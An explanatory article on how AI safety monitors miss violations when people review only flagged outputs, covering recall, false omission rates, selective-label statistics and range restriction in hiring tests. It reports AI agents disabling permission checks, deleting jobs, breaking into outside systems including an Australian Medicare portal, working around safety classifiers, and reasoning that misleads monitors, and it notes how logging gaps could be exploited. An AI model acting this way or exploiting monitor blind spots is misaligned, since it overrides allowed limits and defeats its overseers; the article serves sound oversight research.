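# Estimating what an AI monitor misses when people review only the outputs it flags

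## How automated screening decides what human reviewers see

An AI monitor is an automated system, usually an AI model or a smaller classifier, that scores another AI system's outputs for signs of a violation. A violation might be instructions for making a weapon, or an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by running commands and using software) deleting files without permission. People review only the outputs that the monitor flags. Companies screen customers' conversations and their own internal agents this way.

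Having people review only the outputs a monitor flags makes human review affordable. But because the company has human judgements only for those outputs, it learns a lot about the monitor's false alarms and very little about the violations it missed. Employers who hire only applicants with high test scores have a similar problem, as do doctors who order a biopsy only after a suspicious scan.

Here, a violation is an output that a careful, fully informed reviewer would judge to be of the kind the monitor is meant to catch. An output can therefore be a violation even if nobody has read it, and the monitor can flag outputs that are not violations.

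### From the log to the reviewer

A monitoring pipeline begins when the company logs a transcript of each session. The transcript contains the instructions, the model's replies and, for an agent, the commands it ran, often with the reasoning it wrote before acting. The monitor can't check anything the company fails to log. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the document of that name, describes one such gap at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An employee whose AI use went unlogged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of the sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the incident from the deletion. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs,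 but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

The monitor gives each logged transcript a score. A classifier's score may be an estimated probability, while a monitor built on a language model may follow written instructions about what to look for and return a rating from, say, 0 to 10. The company picks a threshold, and the system flags every transcript that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent transcripts, so the company's choice probably depends heavily on how much time reviewers have.

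Many false alarms come from a few recurring sources, and a second stage can discard those before a person sees them. In an April 2026 risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a second stage that filters out common false positives and then uses hierarchical summarisation to surface the most concerning actions. Anthropic explained in an earlier post that, in this technique, a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, which lets people sort through flagged material faster. Researchers read what remains, which at Anthropic is about 50 agent sessions a week, and decide which to escalate.

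Automated screening and human review usually happen after the agent has acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a research summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls this "offline" monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI both run offline monitoring on their own agents, and GovAI knew of no other company that had published information about doing so. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents by the end of August 2026.

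Anthropic's search of old traffic illustrates how sharply automated screening can reduce what people read. The company's filters against biological-weapons content had been off for outside contractors for nearly a year, across some 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later ran its model Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn from that period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The 30 offer some check on the decision to set red-teaming aside, but they can't show what Sonnet 5 missed, because it had flagged all of them.

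### Why people cannot read everything

If a company logs 1,000,000 transcripts and a reviewer needs five minutes for each, reading them all would take about 83,000 hours, or 46 years of full-time work at 1,800 hours a year. Five minutes is optimistic for agent transcripts, since an agent can work for many hours in one session. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hack involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and some 1.2 million file fragments from a message board. METR's small team needed AI to go through all this material, and spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis.

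After finding that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, a little under 2%. Claude then reviewed those. This search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four, because the method for gathering transcripts had missed the set that contained the fourth.

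Automated review also costs money. OpenAI says its new monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This helps explain why a pipeline would run a cheap check before an expensive one. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

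### Five rates from one table

In the simplest pipeline, one monitor screens the transcripts and reviewers read everything it flags. For example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 transcripts might contain a violation, and the monitor might flag 2,000 transcripts, 600 of which contain one.

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Unflagged | 400 | 997,600 | 998,000 |
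| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only someone who knew the truth about every transcript could fill in the whole table. The company can fill in the flagged row by reading the flagged transcripts, but it knows only the total for the unflagged row. Five rates can be calculated from the full set of counts.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all outputs that are violations | 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1% |
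| Precision | Share of flagged outputs that are violations | 600 / 2,000 = 30% |
| Recall | Share of all violations that the monitor flags | 600 / 1,000 = 60% |
| Miss rate | Share of all violations that go unflagged | 400 / 1,000 = 40% |
| False omission rate | Share of unflagged outputs that are violations | 400 / 998,000 ≈ 0.04% |

Recall and the miss rate add up to 100%. In medicine, recall is called "sensitivity." In e-discovery, where lawyers use software to find relevant documents for a lawsuit, the false omission rate is called "elusion."

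The numbers are invented, but a low base rate seems realistic for misconduct by AI agents. In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that monitoring caught "rare" cases of the model working around safety classifiers. That wording covers only the cases that monitoring caught.

Because violations are this scarce, screening with a precision of 30% helps reviewers find far more of them than random selection would. Seven in ten flagged transcripts contain no violation, but the 2,000 flagged transcripts include 600 that do. A reviewer who picked 2,000 transcripts at random would expect to find about two.

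The miss rate and the false omission rate are easy to confuse because both have the same numerator, the 400 transcripts with violations that the monitor did not flag. The denominator is the 1,000 violations for the miss rate and the 998,000 unflagged transcripts for the false omission rate. A manager who hears that only one unflagged transcript in about 2,500 contains a violation will probably conclude that the monitor works very well, even though it missed 40% of the violations.

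The false omission rate of 0.04% is so small mostly because violations are rare. If the monitor flagged nothing, the rate would equal the base rate of 0.1%, which also sounds excellent. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The monitor sorts 998,200 of the 1,000,000 transcripts correctly, or 99.82%, which is lower than the 99.9% it would score by flagging nothing.

A false omission rate of 0.04% is compatible with almost any miss rate. If the unflagged row stays the same but only 10 of the 2,000 flagged transcripts contain a violation, the false omission rate is still 0.04%, but the monitor has missed 400 of 410 violations, or nearly 98%. If the monitor instead flags 20,000 transcripts and catches 9,600 of 10,000 violations, the false omission rate is again about 0.04% (400 out of 980,000), but the miss rate is 4%.

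An exact formula connects the two:

miss rate = false omission rate × share of outputs left unflagged / base rate

In the example, the share of violations the monitor misses is 0.0004008 × 0.998 / 0.001 = 0.40. Because the monitor leaves almost everything unflagged, dividing the false omission rate by the base rate gives nearly the same answer. But the base rate is hard to know, because it counts every violation, including those in transcripts that nobody has read.

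Someone deciding whether a particular unflagged transcript is safe to rely on needs the false omission rate, but judging how much protection the monitor gives against violations requires the miss rate.

### Recall across several stages

Now put a second stage between the monitor and the reviewers. Suppose it keeps 90% of the violations it receives, so that 540 of the 600 survive, and that reviewers recognise 95% of those, which makes 513. End-to-end recall, the share of all violations that a person finally recognises, is

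0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.513, or 51.3%.

The pipeline as a whole loses 487 violations: 400 at the monitor, 60 at the second stage and 27 in front of a reviewer.

A later stage can't recover violations that an earlier one dropped, so adding a filter either lowers end-to-end recall or leaves it unchanged. Precision usually rises, which can make a pipeline look better than it is. If the second stage also throws out 1,260 of the 1,400 false alarms, reviewers receive 680 transcripts, of which 540 contain a violation, and precision rises from 30% to 79%. Reviewers will notice that they waste less time, but they can't see the 60 violations that no longer reach them. GovAI makes a related complaint that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag constructed attacks in tests, but not how often those attacks are kept by the later filters and reach a person.

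Each rate in the product is conditional on what the earlier stages passed on. The 90% is a share of the violations that the monitor had flagged, and the 95% is a share of those that the second stage had then kept. Writing V for "the transcript contains a violation":

P(recognised | V) = P(flagged | V) × P(kept | flagged, V) × P(recognised | kept, flagged, V)

The combined recall of several screening stages is the product of each stage's recall on the violations that reach it, whether or not the stages tend to make the same mistakes. The product can be wrong if a later stage's recall is measured on all violations instead. The violations that a monitor flags are probably more blatant, so a second stage will tend to do better on them than on violations in general. Suppose a monitor flags 600 of 1,000 violations and the second stage keeps 540 of those, for a combined recall of 54%. If the second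 stage would also keep 160 of the 400 that the monitor missed, its recall when tested on all 1,000 would be 70%. Multiplying 0.60 by 0.70 would then give a combined recall of 42% instead of the correct 54%.

The conditional rates also change when an earlier stage changes. Suppose the company lowers the monitor's threshold until it flags 800 of the 1,000 violations instead of 600. The monitor gave the 200 newly flagged violations low scores, and whatever caused those scores may also lead the later stages to miss them. If the second stage keeps half of them and reviewers recognise 80% of that half, the lower threshold catches 80 more violations and end-to-end recall rises to 59.3%. Replacing 0.60 with 0.80 and leaving the later rates unchanged would overestimate recall at 68.4%.

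One of the four incidents mentioned above gives some evidence of how stages could come to share a blind spot. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. New offline monitors that Anthropic tried on the transcript would have missed the incident because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A second model, or a person in a hurry, could read the same reasoning and make the same mistake.

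The product should also include a factor for gaps in logging and coverage. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring leaves out some agent use, and likens the effect to a fixed reduction in the monitor's recall. If the example also included 250 violations in sessions that the company never logged, the logs would cover 80% of all violations, and end-to-end recall would drop to 513 out of 1,250, or 41%. The factor is the share of violations covered, which matches the share of traffic covered only if violations are no more common in the gaps than elsewhere. That may not hold if an agent knows where the gaps are and misbehaves there. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to exploit the gaps competently unless a prompt supplies the details.

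The company could still find the 87 violations that the second stage and the reviewers missed, because they are all among the 2,000 flagged transcripts. At five minutes each, one person could reread those transcripts in about a month. The 400 violations that the monitor missed are harder to find because they have low scores and are scattered among 997,600 innocent transcripts. What can a company learn about those 400 from records it already has or could feasibly collect?

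## Why the flagged outputs alone cannot reveal the miss rate

However carefully reviewers read the 2,000 flagged transcripts, they can't learn from them how many violations the monitor missed. The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can calculate the miss rate without knowing the number of unflagged violations.
2. Reviewers label only the flagged transcripts.
3. Any number of unflagged violations, from none to all 998,000, fits the same labels on the flagged transcripts.

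The labels are therefore consistent with almost any miss rate. Only the third premise needs defending. If we replaced some innocent unflagged transcripts in the running example with violations that get the same low scores, the company's scores, flags and labels would all stay the same. The text of the unflagged transcripts would be different, but nobody has read it.

### Three worlds with the same flagged transcripts

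In each of the worlds below, the monitor flags 2,000 of 1,000,000 transcripts and reviewers confirm 600 violations among them.

| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged violations | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Precision | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Unflagged violations | 0 | 400 | 9,400 |
| Base rate | 0.06% | 0.1% | 1% |
| False omission rate | 0% | 0.04% | 0.94% |
| Miss rate | 0% | 40% | 94% |

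World B is the running example. The monitor is perfect in World A and nearly useless in World C, but reviewers give managers in both worlds identical reports.

If m is the number of unflagged violations, the miss rate is m / (600 + m). It could be anywhere from 0%, if m is zero, to 99.94%, if all 998,000 unflagged transcripts contain violations. Evidence from outside the flagged transcripts about how common violations are can narrow this range. If the company had good reason to think that no more than 0.2% of transcripts contain a violation, there could be at most 1,400 misses, and the miss rate could be at most 70%.

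Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. After ten million transcripts, the company would know the monitor's precision very accurately, but the miss rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 99.94%. Econometricians call a quantity "not identified" when even unlimited data of that kind would leave it undetermined. They have studied this situation under the name "selective labels", where an earlier decision determines which outcomes people can see. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that a model's average error over the whole population is not identified in this situation without further assumptions.

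*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses two further assumptions that together give an exact answer. The first is that labels are missing at random, meaning that whether a case has a label tells nothing more about its true state once the recorded data are taken into account. The second is overlap, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. A monitoring pipeline may well satisfy the missing-at-random assumption, because the score alone decides what reviewers read. But it fails overlap, because a transcript that scores below the threshold has no chance of review. This is probably why De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard adjustments for biased samples often fail on selective labels, even when the data include everything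 that influenced the decision.

Differences between decision-makers can sometimes substitute for a random sample. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, consider settings such as bail, where one judge may release a defendant whom another would have detained. Even with this variation, they call the assumptions needed for an exact answer "overly strong" and derive bounds instead. A pipeline with one monitor and one threshold does not have this variation.

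The company could also look at how the share of violations falls as scores drop toward the threshold, and extend that curve to lower scores. This might give a decent guess, but it would require assuming the curve's shape below the threshold, where nobody has read the transcripts. Corrections for range restriction in personnel selection rely on similar assumptions.

### The equation that links the two rates

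Rearranging the earlier formula for the miss rate gives the false omission rate in terms of recall and the flag rate, which is the share of all outputs that the monitor flags:

false omission rate = base rate × (1 − recall) / (1 − flag rate)

In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) prove the same identity for a system that sends a language model's least trusted answers to review and releases the rest. They call the error rate among the released answers "residual risk". They point out that once the base rate and the review budget are fixed, recall and residual risk determine each other, so the two are not independent evidence. A company that reports both has therefore not given two separate reasons to trust its monitor.

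Gulati and Wunder could measure both rates because they used mathematics problems with known answers. When 5% of answers went to review, a probe of the model's internal activations found between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the model's own judgement did. A company monitoring real traffic has no answer key for the transcripts it doesn't read.

Reviewing the flagged transcripts does supply a second equation, since there are two ways to write the share of all outputs that are caught violations:

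base rate × recall = flag rate × precision = 0.002 × 0.30 = 0.0006

The company knows the flag rate and the precision, which leaves three unknowns (the base rate, recall and the false omission rate) but only two equations. Both equations hold if the base rate is 0.06% and recall is 100%, if the base rate is 0.1% and recall is 60%, or if the base rate is 1% and recall is 6%.

One more fact, such as the base rate, would let the company calculate recall. Counting only its own confirmed violations would give a base rate of 0.06% and a recall of 100%, because using that count means assuming the monitor missed nothing. A base rate from another product or an earlier year might work, but any error in it would carry over to the recall estimate. If the true base rate is 0.1% and the company uses 0.08%, it will calculate a recall of 75% instead of 60%.

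The missing fact could also come from a random sample of unflagged transcripts. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) shows how to convert an upper limit on the rate of relevant items in the excluded pool into a lower limit on recall. If a sample established that at most 0.1% of the unflagged transcripts contain a violation, there could be at most 998 misses, and recall would be at least 600 / 1,598, or about 38%. Establishing such a limit can require reading many transcripts when violations are this rare.

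### Errors from scoring only the reviewed cases

Suppose a team uses its 2,000 reviewed transcripts as a test set to calculate the monitor's recall. The result will be 100%, however many violations the monitor misses in other transcripts, because the test set contains only transcripts the monitor flagged.

A recall of exactly 100% might make someone suspicious, but the mistake is harder to spot when the team uses the same test set to try a stricter threshold. If the stricter threshold keeps 500 of the 600 known violations, recall on the test set is 83%, but the monitor now catches only 500 of all 1,000 violations, or 50%. Doctors have a similar problem, called verification bias, when they give the definitive test only to some patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, cites earlier work showing that evaluating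 a model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially distort its measured performance.

Comparing monitors using only the outputs one of them flagged favours that monitor. If an old monitor caught 600 violations and missed 400, a new one could catch 480 of those 600 and 320 of those 400. The new monitor would catch 800 violations in total, 200 more than the old one. But reviewers would have labelled only the 600 violations the old monitor caught, so the old monitor would appear to catch all of them and the new one only 480.

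| Violations used for the comparison | Old monitor's recall | New monitor's recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Those the old monitor flagged | 600 / 600 = 100% | 480 / 600 = 80% |
| Those either monitor flagged | 600 / 920 = 65% | 800 / 920 = 87% |
| All violations | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |

The new monitor looks clearly worse than the old one when the team tests both only on the old monitor's flags, although it is much better. The team can also underestimate its precision. If the new monitor flags 2,000 transcripts and 800 contain violations, its true precision is 40%. But a team that assumes unlabeled transcripts contain no violations would count only 480 and calculate a precision of 24%.

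Reviewing everything that either monitor flags corrects most of this. Both recall estimates are still too high, because reviewers haven't found the 80 violations that both monitors missed. But the ratio between the estimates is right, because the new monitor catches a third more violations than the old one (800 against 600), whatever the total is.

A recent study of literature screening had both problems. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) compared nine sets of screening decisions on 1,131 titles and abstracts about the social meaning of gaze. The lead reviewer made one set, a team of four assistants made another, and large language models made seven. A record went forward to full-text assessment if any of four chosen workflows (two human and two model-based) kept it. The four workflows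 all rejected the same 209 records, so nobody assessed those in full, and the researchers couldn't obtain the full text of another 63.

The researchers found 316 eligible records among the remaining 859. The lead reviewer had kept 262 of these, or 83%. The researchers call this "operational" recall because some of the 209 rejected records may also have been eligible. If all of them were, the lead reviewer's recall would fall to 262 / 525, or 50%, even without counting the 63 missing texts. This range is wide, but much narrower than the AI monitor's, because the four workflows together rejected less than a fifth of the records.

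A later model run kept 13 of the 209 records. When the researchers reread their titles and abstracts, they judged 11 clearly out of scope but thought the other two should have gone to full-text assessment. The run got no credit for these two because the researchers had already fixed the list of eligible records. Its operational recall of 80% could measure only how well it recovered records the earlier workflows had found.

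Retraining can build the same bias into the monitor. If the company trains its next monitor on the reviewed transcripts, the training data will include 600 violations and 1,400 false alarms but none of the 400 misses. The new monitor will learn to separate the violations the old monitor caught from its false alarms. Its precision will probably improve, which will look like progress.

Adding the unflagged transcripts to the training data as examples of innocent behaviour is worse. The company would then train its monitor to let 400 of the 1,000 violations through. Only 0.04% of those labels would be wrong, so someone spot-checking them would probably not notice.

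Each new monitor's flags also determine which transcripts reviewers label for the next round of training. The new monitor might still catch some of the 400 by generalising from the violations in its training data, and reviewers could then add them to that data. But if every version gives some type of violation a low score, reviewers will never label an example of it. If they also reviewed a random sample of unflagged transcripts in each round, they could find and label such violations.

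### Precision, flag counts and agreement

High precision is weak evidence of a low miss rate, partly because a company can usually raise precision by flagging fewer transcripts. If a stricter threshold flagged only 300 transcripts, and 270 of them were violations, precision would be 90% and the miss rate would be 73%.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a case where checking only the flagged items would have missed the main problem. A language model labelled job postings as remote or not, and researchers used the labels in a statistical analysis of pay. Anyone who read a sample of the postings labelled "remote" would have found the label almost always right. Removing the few false positives changed the result by less than a hundredth of a log point, or roughly 1% of pay. The remote postings the model missed distorted the result much more, because they were counted in the comparison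 group of supposedly non-remote jobs. Where remote work was most likely, as many as 26% of the unflagged postings were actually remote.

Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. For *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), researchers checked 480 newspaper articles that their keyword dictionary had flagged, enough to estimate precision to within about 3 or 4 percentage points. They also checked 120 near-misses that the dictionary hadn't flagged, but considered this too few for a usable estimate of recall across all the articles, so they did not report one.

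A fall in the number of confirmed violations can mean that the agent commits fewer violations or that the monitor catches a smaller share of them. Suppose the count drops from 600 to 300 after the company updates its agent. The agent may now commit 500 violations instead of 1,000, with the monitor still catching 60% of them. Or it may still commit 1,000, with the monitor catching only 30%, for instance because the updated agent writes less about its plans in its reasoning. Reviewers can't tell which happened from the flagged transcripts alone.

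The company can learn little about misses from agreement between successive stages, because a later stage usually examines only what an earlier one passed on. If a later stage in a pipeline such as OpenAI's confirms nearly everything it receives, that is evidence of the earlier stage's precision, but it provides no evidence about the transcripts that never reached the later stage.

Even two monitors that both read everything can agree almost perfectly and still be of little use. If each flags 2,000 of the same 1,000,000 transcripts and they have no flags in common, they still agree on 996,000 transcripts, or 99.6%, nearly all of which are innocent.

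In the screening study, agreement was a poor guide to recall. Two runs of the same model with the same instructions agreed on 91.7% of records, but together they found only 276 of the 316 eligible ones. The lead reviewer and the team of assistants agreed on 72.8% of records but together found 310 eligible ones, because each caught many that the other had missed. High agreement may only mean that two screeners make the same mistakes.

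### Whether serious misses come to light anyway

One might object that this matters little for serious violations because people complain about the harm they cause, and that a company that hears of no serious incidents can therefore infer that its monitor missed few or none.

This inference is reasonable for some violations. When an agent deletes files that people are using, they will notice quickly and can probably work out what happened. This is how Anthropic learned about the unlogged agent that deleted jobs on its computing cluster. But the inference holds only if, almost every time, someone notices the harm, connects it to the AI system and tells the company. Even then, the company finds out only after the damage that the monitor was meant to prevent or limit.

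Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta about content moderation, work out what complaints can prove. If a user reports something the platform left up and the platform confirms that it broke the rules, the platform has found a miss. Confirmed reports therefore set a minimum number of misses and a maximum for recall:

recall ≤ caught violations / (caught violations + confirmed reports of misses)

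In the running example, 100 confirmed reports about unflagged transcripts would mean that recall is at most 600 / 700, or 86%. Only 32 would be enough to refute a claim that the monitor catches 95% of violations. The limit holds regardless of who complains or how few people do, though fewer complaints make it looser. The company must exclude reports that weren't genuine misses and count violations caught by its other systems, or the limit will come out too low.

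Complaints can't show that recall is high, however. Agarwal and colleagues would describe a part of the platform with no such finding as "unexamined", and they warn that a falling number of confirmed reports is never an improvement in itself. Estimating the total number of misses from complaints would require knowing what share of misses people report. If they report a quarter, 100 reports imply 400 misses, but if they report only 1%, the same 100 reports imply 10,000.

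Some serious violations are unlikely to draw complaints. A user who asks for instructions for making a weapon and gets them has little reason to report it. In other cases the victim doesn't know about the violation. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of evaluation and training runs. The team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, and staff there first saw the email the next day, 12 weeks after the breach.

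OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, so patients probably had no harm to report. Besides the Medicare portal, SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists websites and systems linked to three other bodies: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a state crime statistics bureau and a state health department. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI's account of how it became aware of the problem begins after the Hugging Face incident. This suggests that one known incident can lead a company to others, but only if it goes back and looks for them.

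Harm can also be severe and visible without anyone tracing it to the screening tool. Programmes that use AI to read chest X-rays for tuberculosis send people with suspicious scans for a confirmatory test. But some send people home without one if they have a low AI score, no symptoms and no other known risk factors. dgdalisay's *The Unverified Negatives* cites an evaluation in the Philippines that identified 40,486 people without symptoms whom the AI had cleared and who received no confirmatory test. Anyone wrongly cleared may infect their household and return later with more advanced disease. Doctors will then treat the disease, but the programme has no record connecting it to the earlier scan. If the programme finds fewer cases than expected, its managers are likely to blame other parts of the health system, and could do so for years while the AI's miss rate rises.

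## Range restriction and its correction in personnel selection

Employers had to deal with selective labels long before AI companies did. An employer that tests every applicant and hires those with high scores later sees how well its hires do their jobs, but never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. It therefore can't directly check how well the test predicts performance among all applicants.

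Psychologists measure how well a hiring test predicts job performance by the correlation between test scores and performance, which they call the test's "validity". A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. An employer wants to know the validity among all applicants, because it has to choose among them, but it can calculate the correlation only among the people it hired.

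The correlation between test scores and job performance usually comes out too low when it is measured only among people who were hired. Suppose an employer hires only applicants who score above 80 out of 100. The people it hires differ little in their scores, so most of the differences in their work must come from other things, such as motivation or a good manager. The test will look almost irrelevant, even if these people would do much better work than applicants who scored 40. Psychologists call this narrowing of scores "range restriction".

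The employer does know how the applicants it rejected scored on the test. In 1903 the statistician Karl Pearson published corrections that use the spread of scores in the whole group to estimate what the correlation would have been without the selection.

### The correction for direct selection

Selection is "direct" when the employer hires on the test score alone, from the top down. The standard correction for direct selection, which psychologists call Thorndike's Case 2, is

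R = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people hired and R is the estimated correlation among all applicants. U is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores of those hired. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how widely scores spread around their average.)

The formula follows from two assumptions. One is that average performance rises by the same amount, b, for each extra point on the test, whether or not the applicant was hired. The other is that people with the same score vary in their performance by the same amount, e, at every score. If s is the SD of scores among those hired, then

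r / √(1 − r²) = b × s / e

Among all applicants, b and e are the same but the SD of scores is U times larger. So

R / √(1 − R²) = U × r / √(1 − r²)

and solving for R gives Case 2. The derivation also explains why, as Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) point out in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, direct selection distorts the correlation but not the slope b. An employer who only wants to know how much performance improves per test point may not need a correction at all.

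If scores follow a bell curve and the employer hires the top half of applicants, the SD among those hired is about 0.60 of the SD among all applicants, so U is 1 / 0.60, or about 1.67. A correlation of 0.30 among those hired then becomes

R = 0.30 × 1.67 / √(1 + 0.09 × 1.78) ≈ 0.46

The correction raises the correlation by about 55%. Stricter hiring makes it larger.

| Share of applicants hired | SD among those hired (applicants = 1) | U | Corrected validity if r = 0.30 |
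|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 0.84 | 1.19 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 1.94 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 2.43 | 0.61 |

With a U of 1.10, the same correlation of 0.30 would rise only to 0.33, so a researcher who uses 1.67 when the right value is 1.10 will make the test look much better than it is.

A researcher who knows only what share of applicants an employer hires could easily make this mistake by reading U off a table like this one. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from 174 American colleges and universities, which offered places to 62% of their applicants on average. If the colleges had chosen students only by their scores on the SAT, a standard admissions test, U would have been 1.54, but the average U calculated from the actual scores was 1.2. A correlation of 0.30 would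 be corrected to 0.44 using the first value and to 0.35 using the second.

### When employers select on something else

The colleges' U was smaller because they also considered other things, such as school grades. Selection is "indirect" when the employer hires on something other than the test score. For example, an employer might hire people based on an interview, and a psychologist might give them a test years later to find out whether the test is worth using. Hiring on the interview narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that people who interview well also tend to do well on the test.

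Sackett and colleagues calculate this narrowing in two steps, which simplify to one formula:

(SD among those hired / SD among applicants)² = 1 − c²k

Here c is the correlation between interview and test scores among all applicants, and k is the share of the variance in interview scores that hiring removes. Hiring the top half removes about 64% of that variance. If c is 0.5, hiring also removes c² × k = 0.25 × 0.64, or 16%, of the variance in test scores. Because the SD is the square root of the variance, the SD of test scores falls to 0.92 of its original value, and U is 1.09. If c is 0.3, U is 1.03.

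Indirect selection usually narrows the range of scores only slightly, because the formula squares c and c is seldom large. The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues found between different selection methods were about 0.50. If an employer hired people on an older version of the same test, c might be 0.9 and U about 1.44, but Sackett and colleagues think this is uncommon. Random error in the test makes the narrowing smaller still, because selecting people by interview doesn't reduce that error.

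Indirect selection can substantially lower a test's correlation with performance even when it barely narrows the range of test scores. Suppose that, among all applicants, performance correlates 0.30 with the test and 0.40 with the interview, and the test and interview correlate 0.50 with each other. If the employer hires the top half on the interview, the SD of test scores falls by only 8%, but the test's correlation with performance falls to about 0.20. Applicants with low test scores had to interview well for some other reason to get hired, and whatever made them interview well probably also makes them better at the job. Low-scoring employees are therefore better workers, on average, than low-scoring applicants, which makes the test look less useful.

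Case 2 would not fix this, because with a U of 1.09 it would raise the correlation only from 0.20 to 0.22. Researchers can also use Pearson's approach for indirect selection, but they then need to know how the interview scores relate to the test and to performance, and many employers never record those scores.

### The assumptions and the evidence for them

Even when selection is direct and U is known exactly, the correction depends on the two assumptions holding for applicants whom nobody has seen at work. An employer can plot performance against scores for the people it hired and check whether the relationship looks straight. But it has no performance data below the hiring threshold, where the correction assumes the same line continues.

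For the employer who hired the top half of applicants and found a correlation of 0.30, Case 2 gives 0.46 for all applicants. This assumes that performance changes with score at the same rate below the threshold as above it. If everyone in the bottom half would instead perform about as well as someone who only just passed, the true correlation would be about 0.25, lower than among those hired. If performance falls twice as steeply below the threshold as above it, the true correlation would be about 0.61. The data on the people hired would look the same in all three cases. An AI company that used the formula on its monitor would be making the same kind of guess about the outputs the monitor didn't flag.

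Even if test scores and performance are linearly related, the correction will be too large when performance varies more among low scorers than among high scorers.

Few users of the correction seem to test these assumptions. Schonemann and Heene (2009) argue in *Predictive validities* that real data rarely satisfy them. Their main evidence is a 1960 study by Frederic Lord, who found that as ability rose, errors in test scores grew among low-ability people and shrank among high-ability people. Lord's results seem to come from floor and ceiling effects, which arise when a test is too hard or too easy for some test-takers.

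Lord studied how far people's test scores stray from their true ability, whereas the correction requires that job performance vary equally at every test score. A test that is too easy could well violate that assumption too, since the best applicants would all get nearly full marks and the line relating scores to performance would bend near the top. But Lord's study doesn't show how often this happens with tests and job performance. Schonemann and Heene also cite a 1988 study for the claim that violations can make corrected validities too high. This evidence is weaker than their conclusion needs, although it gives researchers no reason to trust the assumptions either.

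Their examples of large corrections are more worrying. They criticise a report on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for admission to American graduate schools, that corrected correlations with students' later grades for range restriction. The correction raised one correlation from 0.25 to 0.50 and another, from a biology department with 15 students, from 0.36 to 0.84. Fifteen students are far too few to estimate a correlation well, and the correction magnifies the chance error along with the real relationship.

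Schonemann and Heene suggest instead giving the test to a random sample of applicants, admitting all of them whatever they score, and calculating the correlation after a year. This requires neither U nor an assumption about the shape of the line. But it means admitting some people who will probably fail, which may be why they could find nobody who had tried it in the GRE's 70 years. A company that reads a random sample of unflagged transcripts avoids this problem and pays only for the reviewers' time.

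### Correction factors from the wrong studies

Psychologists usually combine many studies in a meta-analysis and correct the average, rather than correcting each study separately. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised the meta-analyses of 19 selection methods, and their figures became the standard. By 2023 other works had cited the summary more than 6,500 times.

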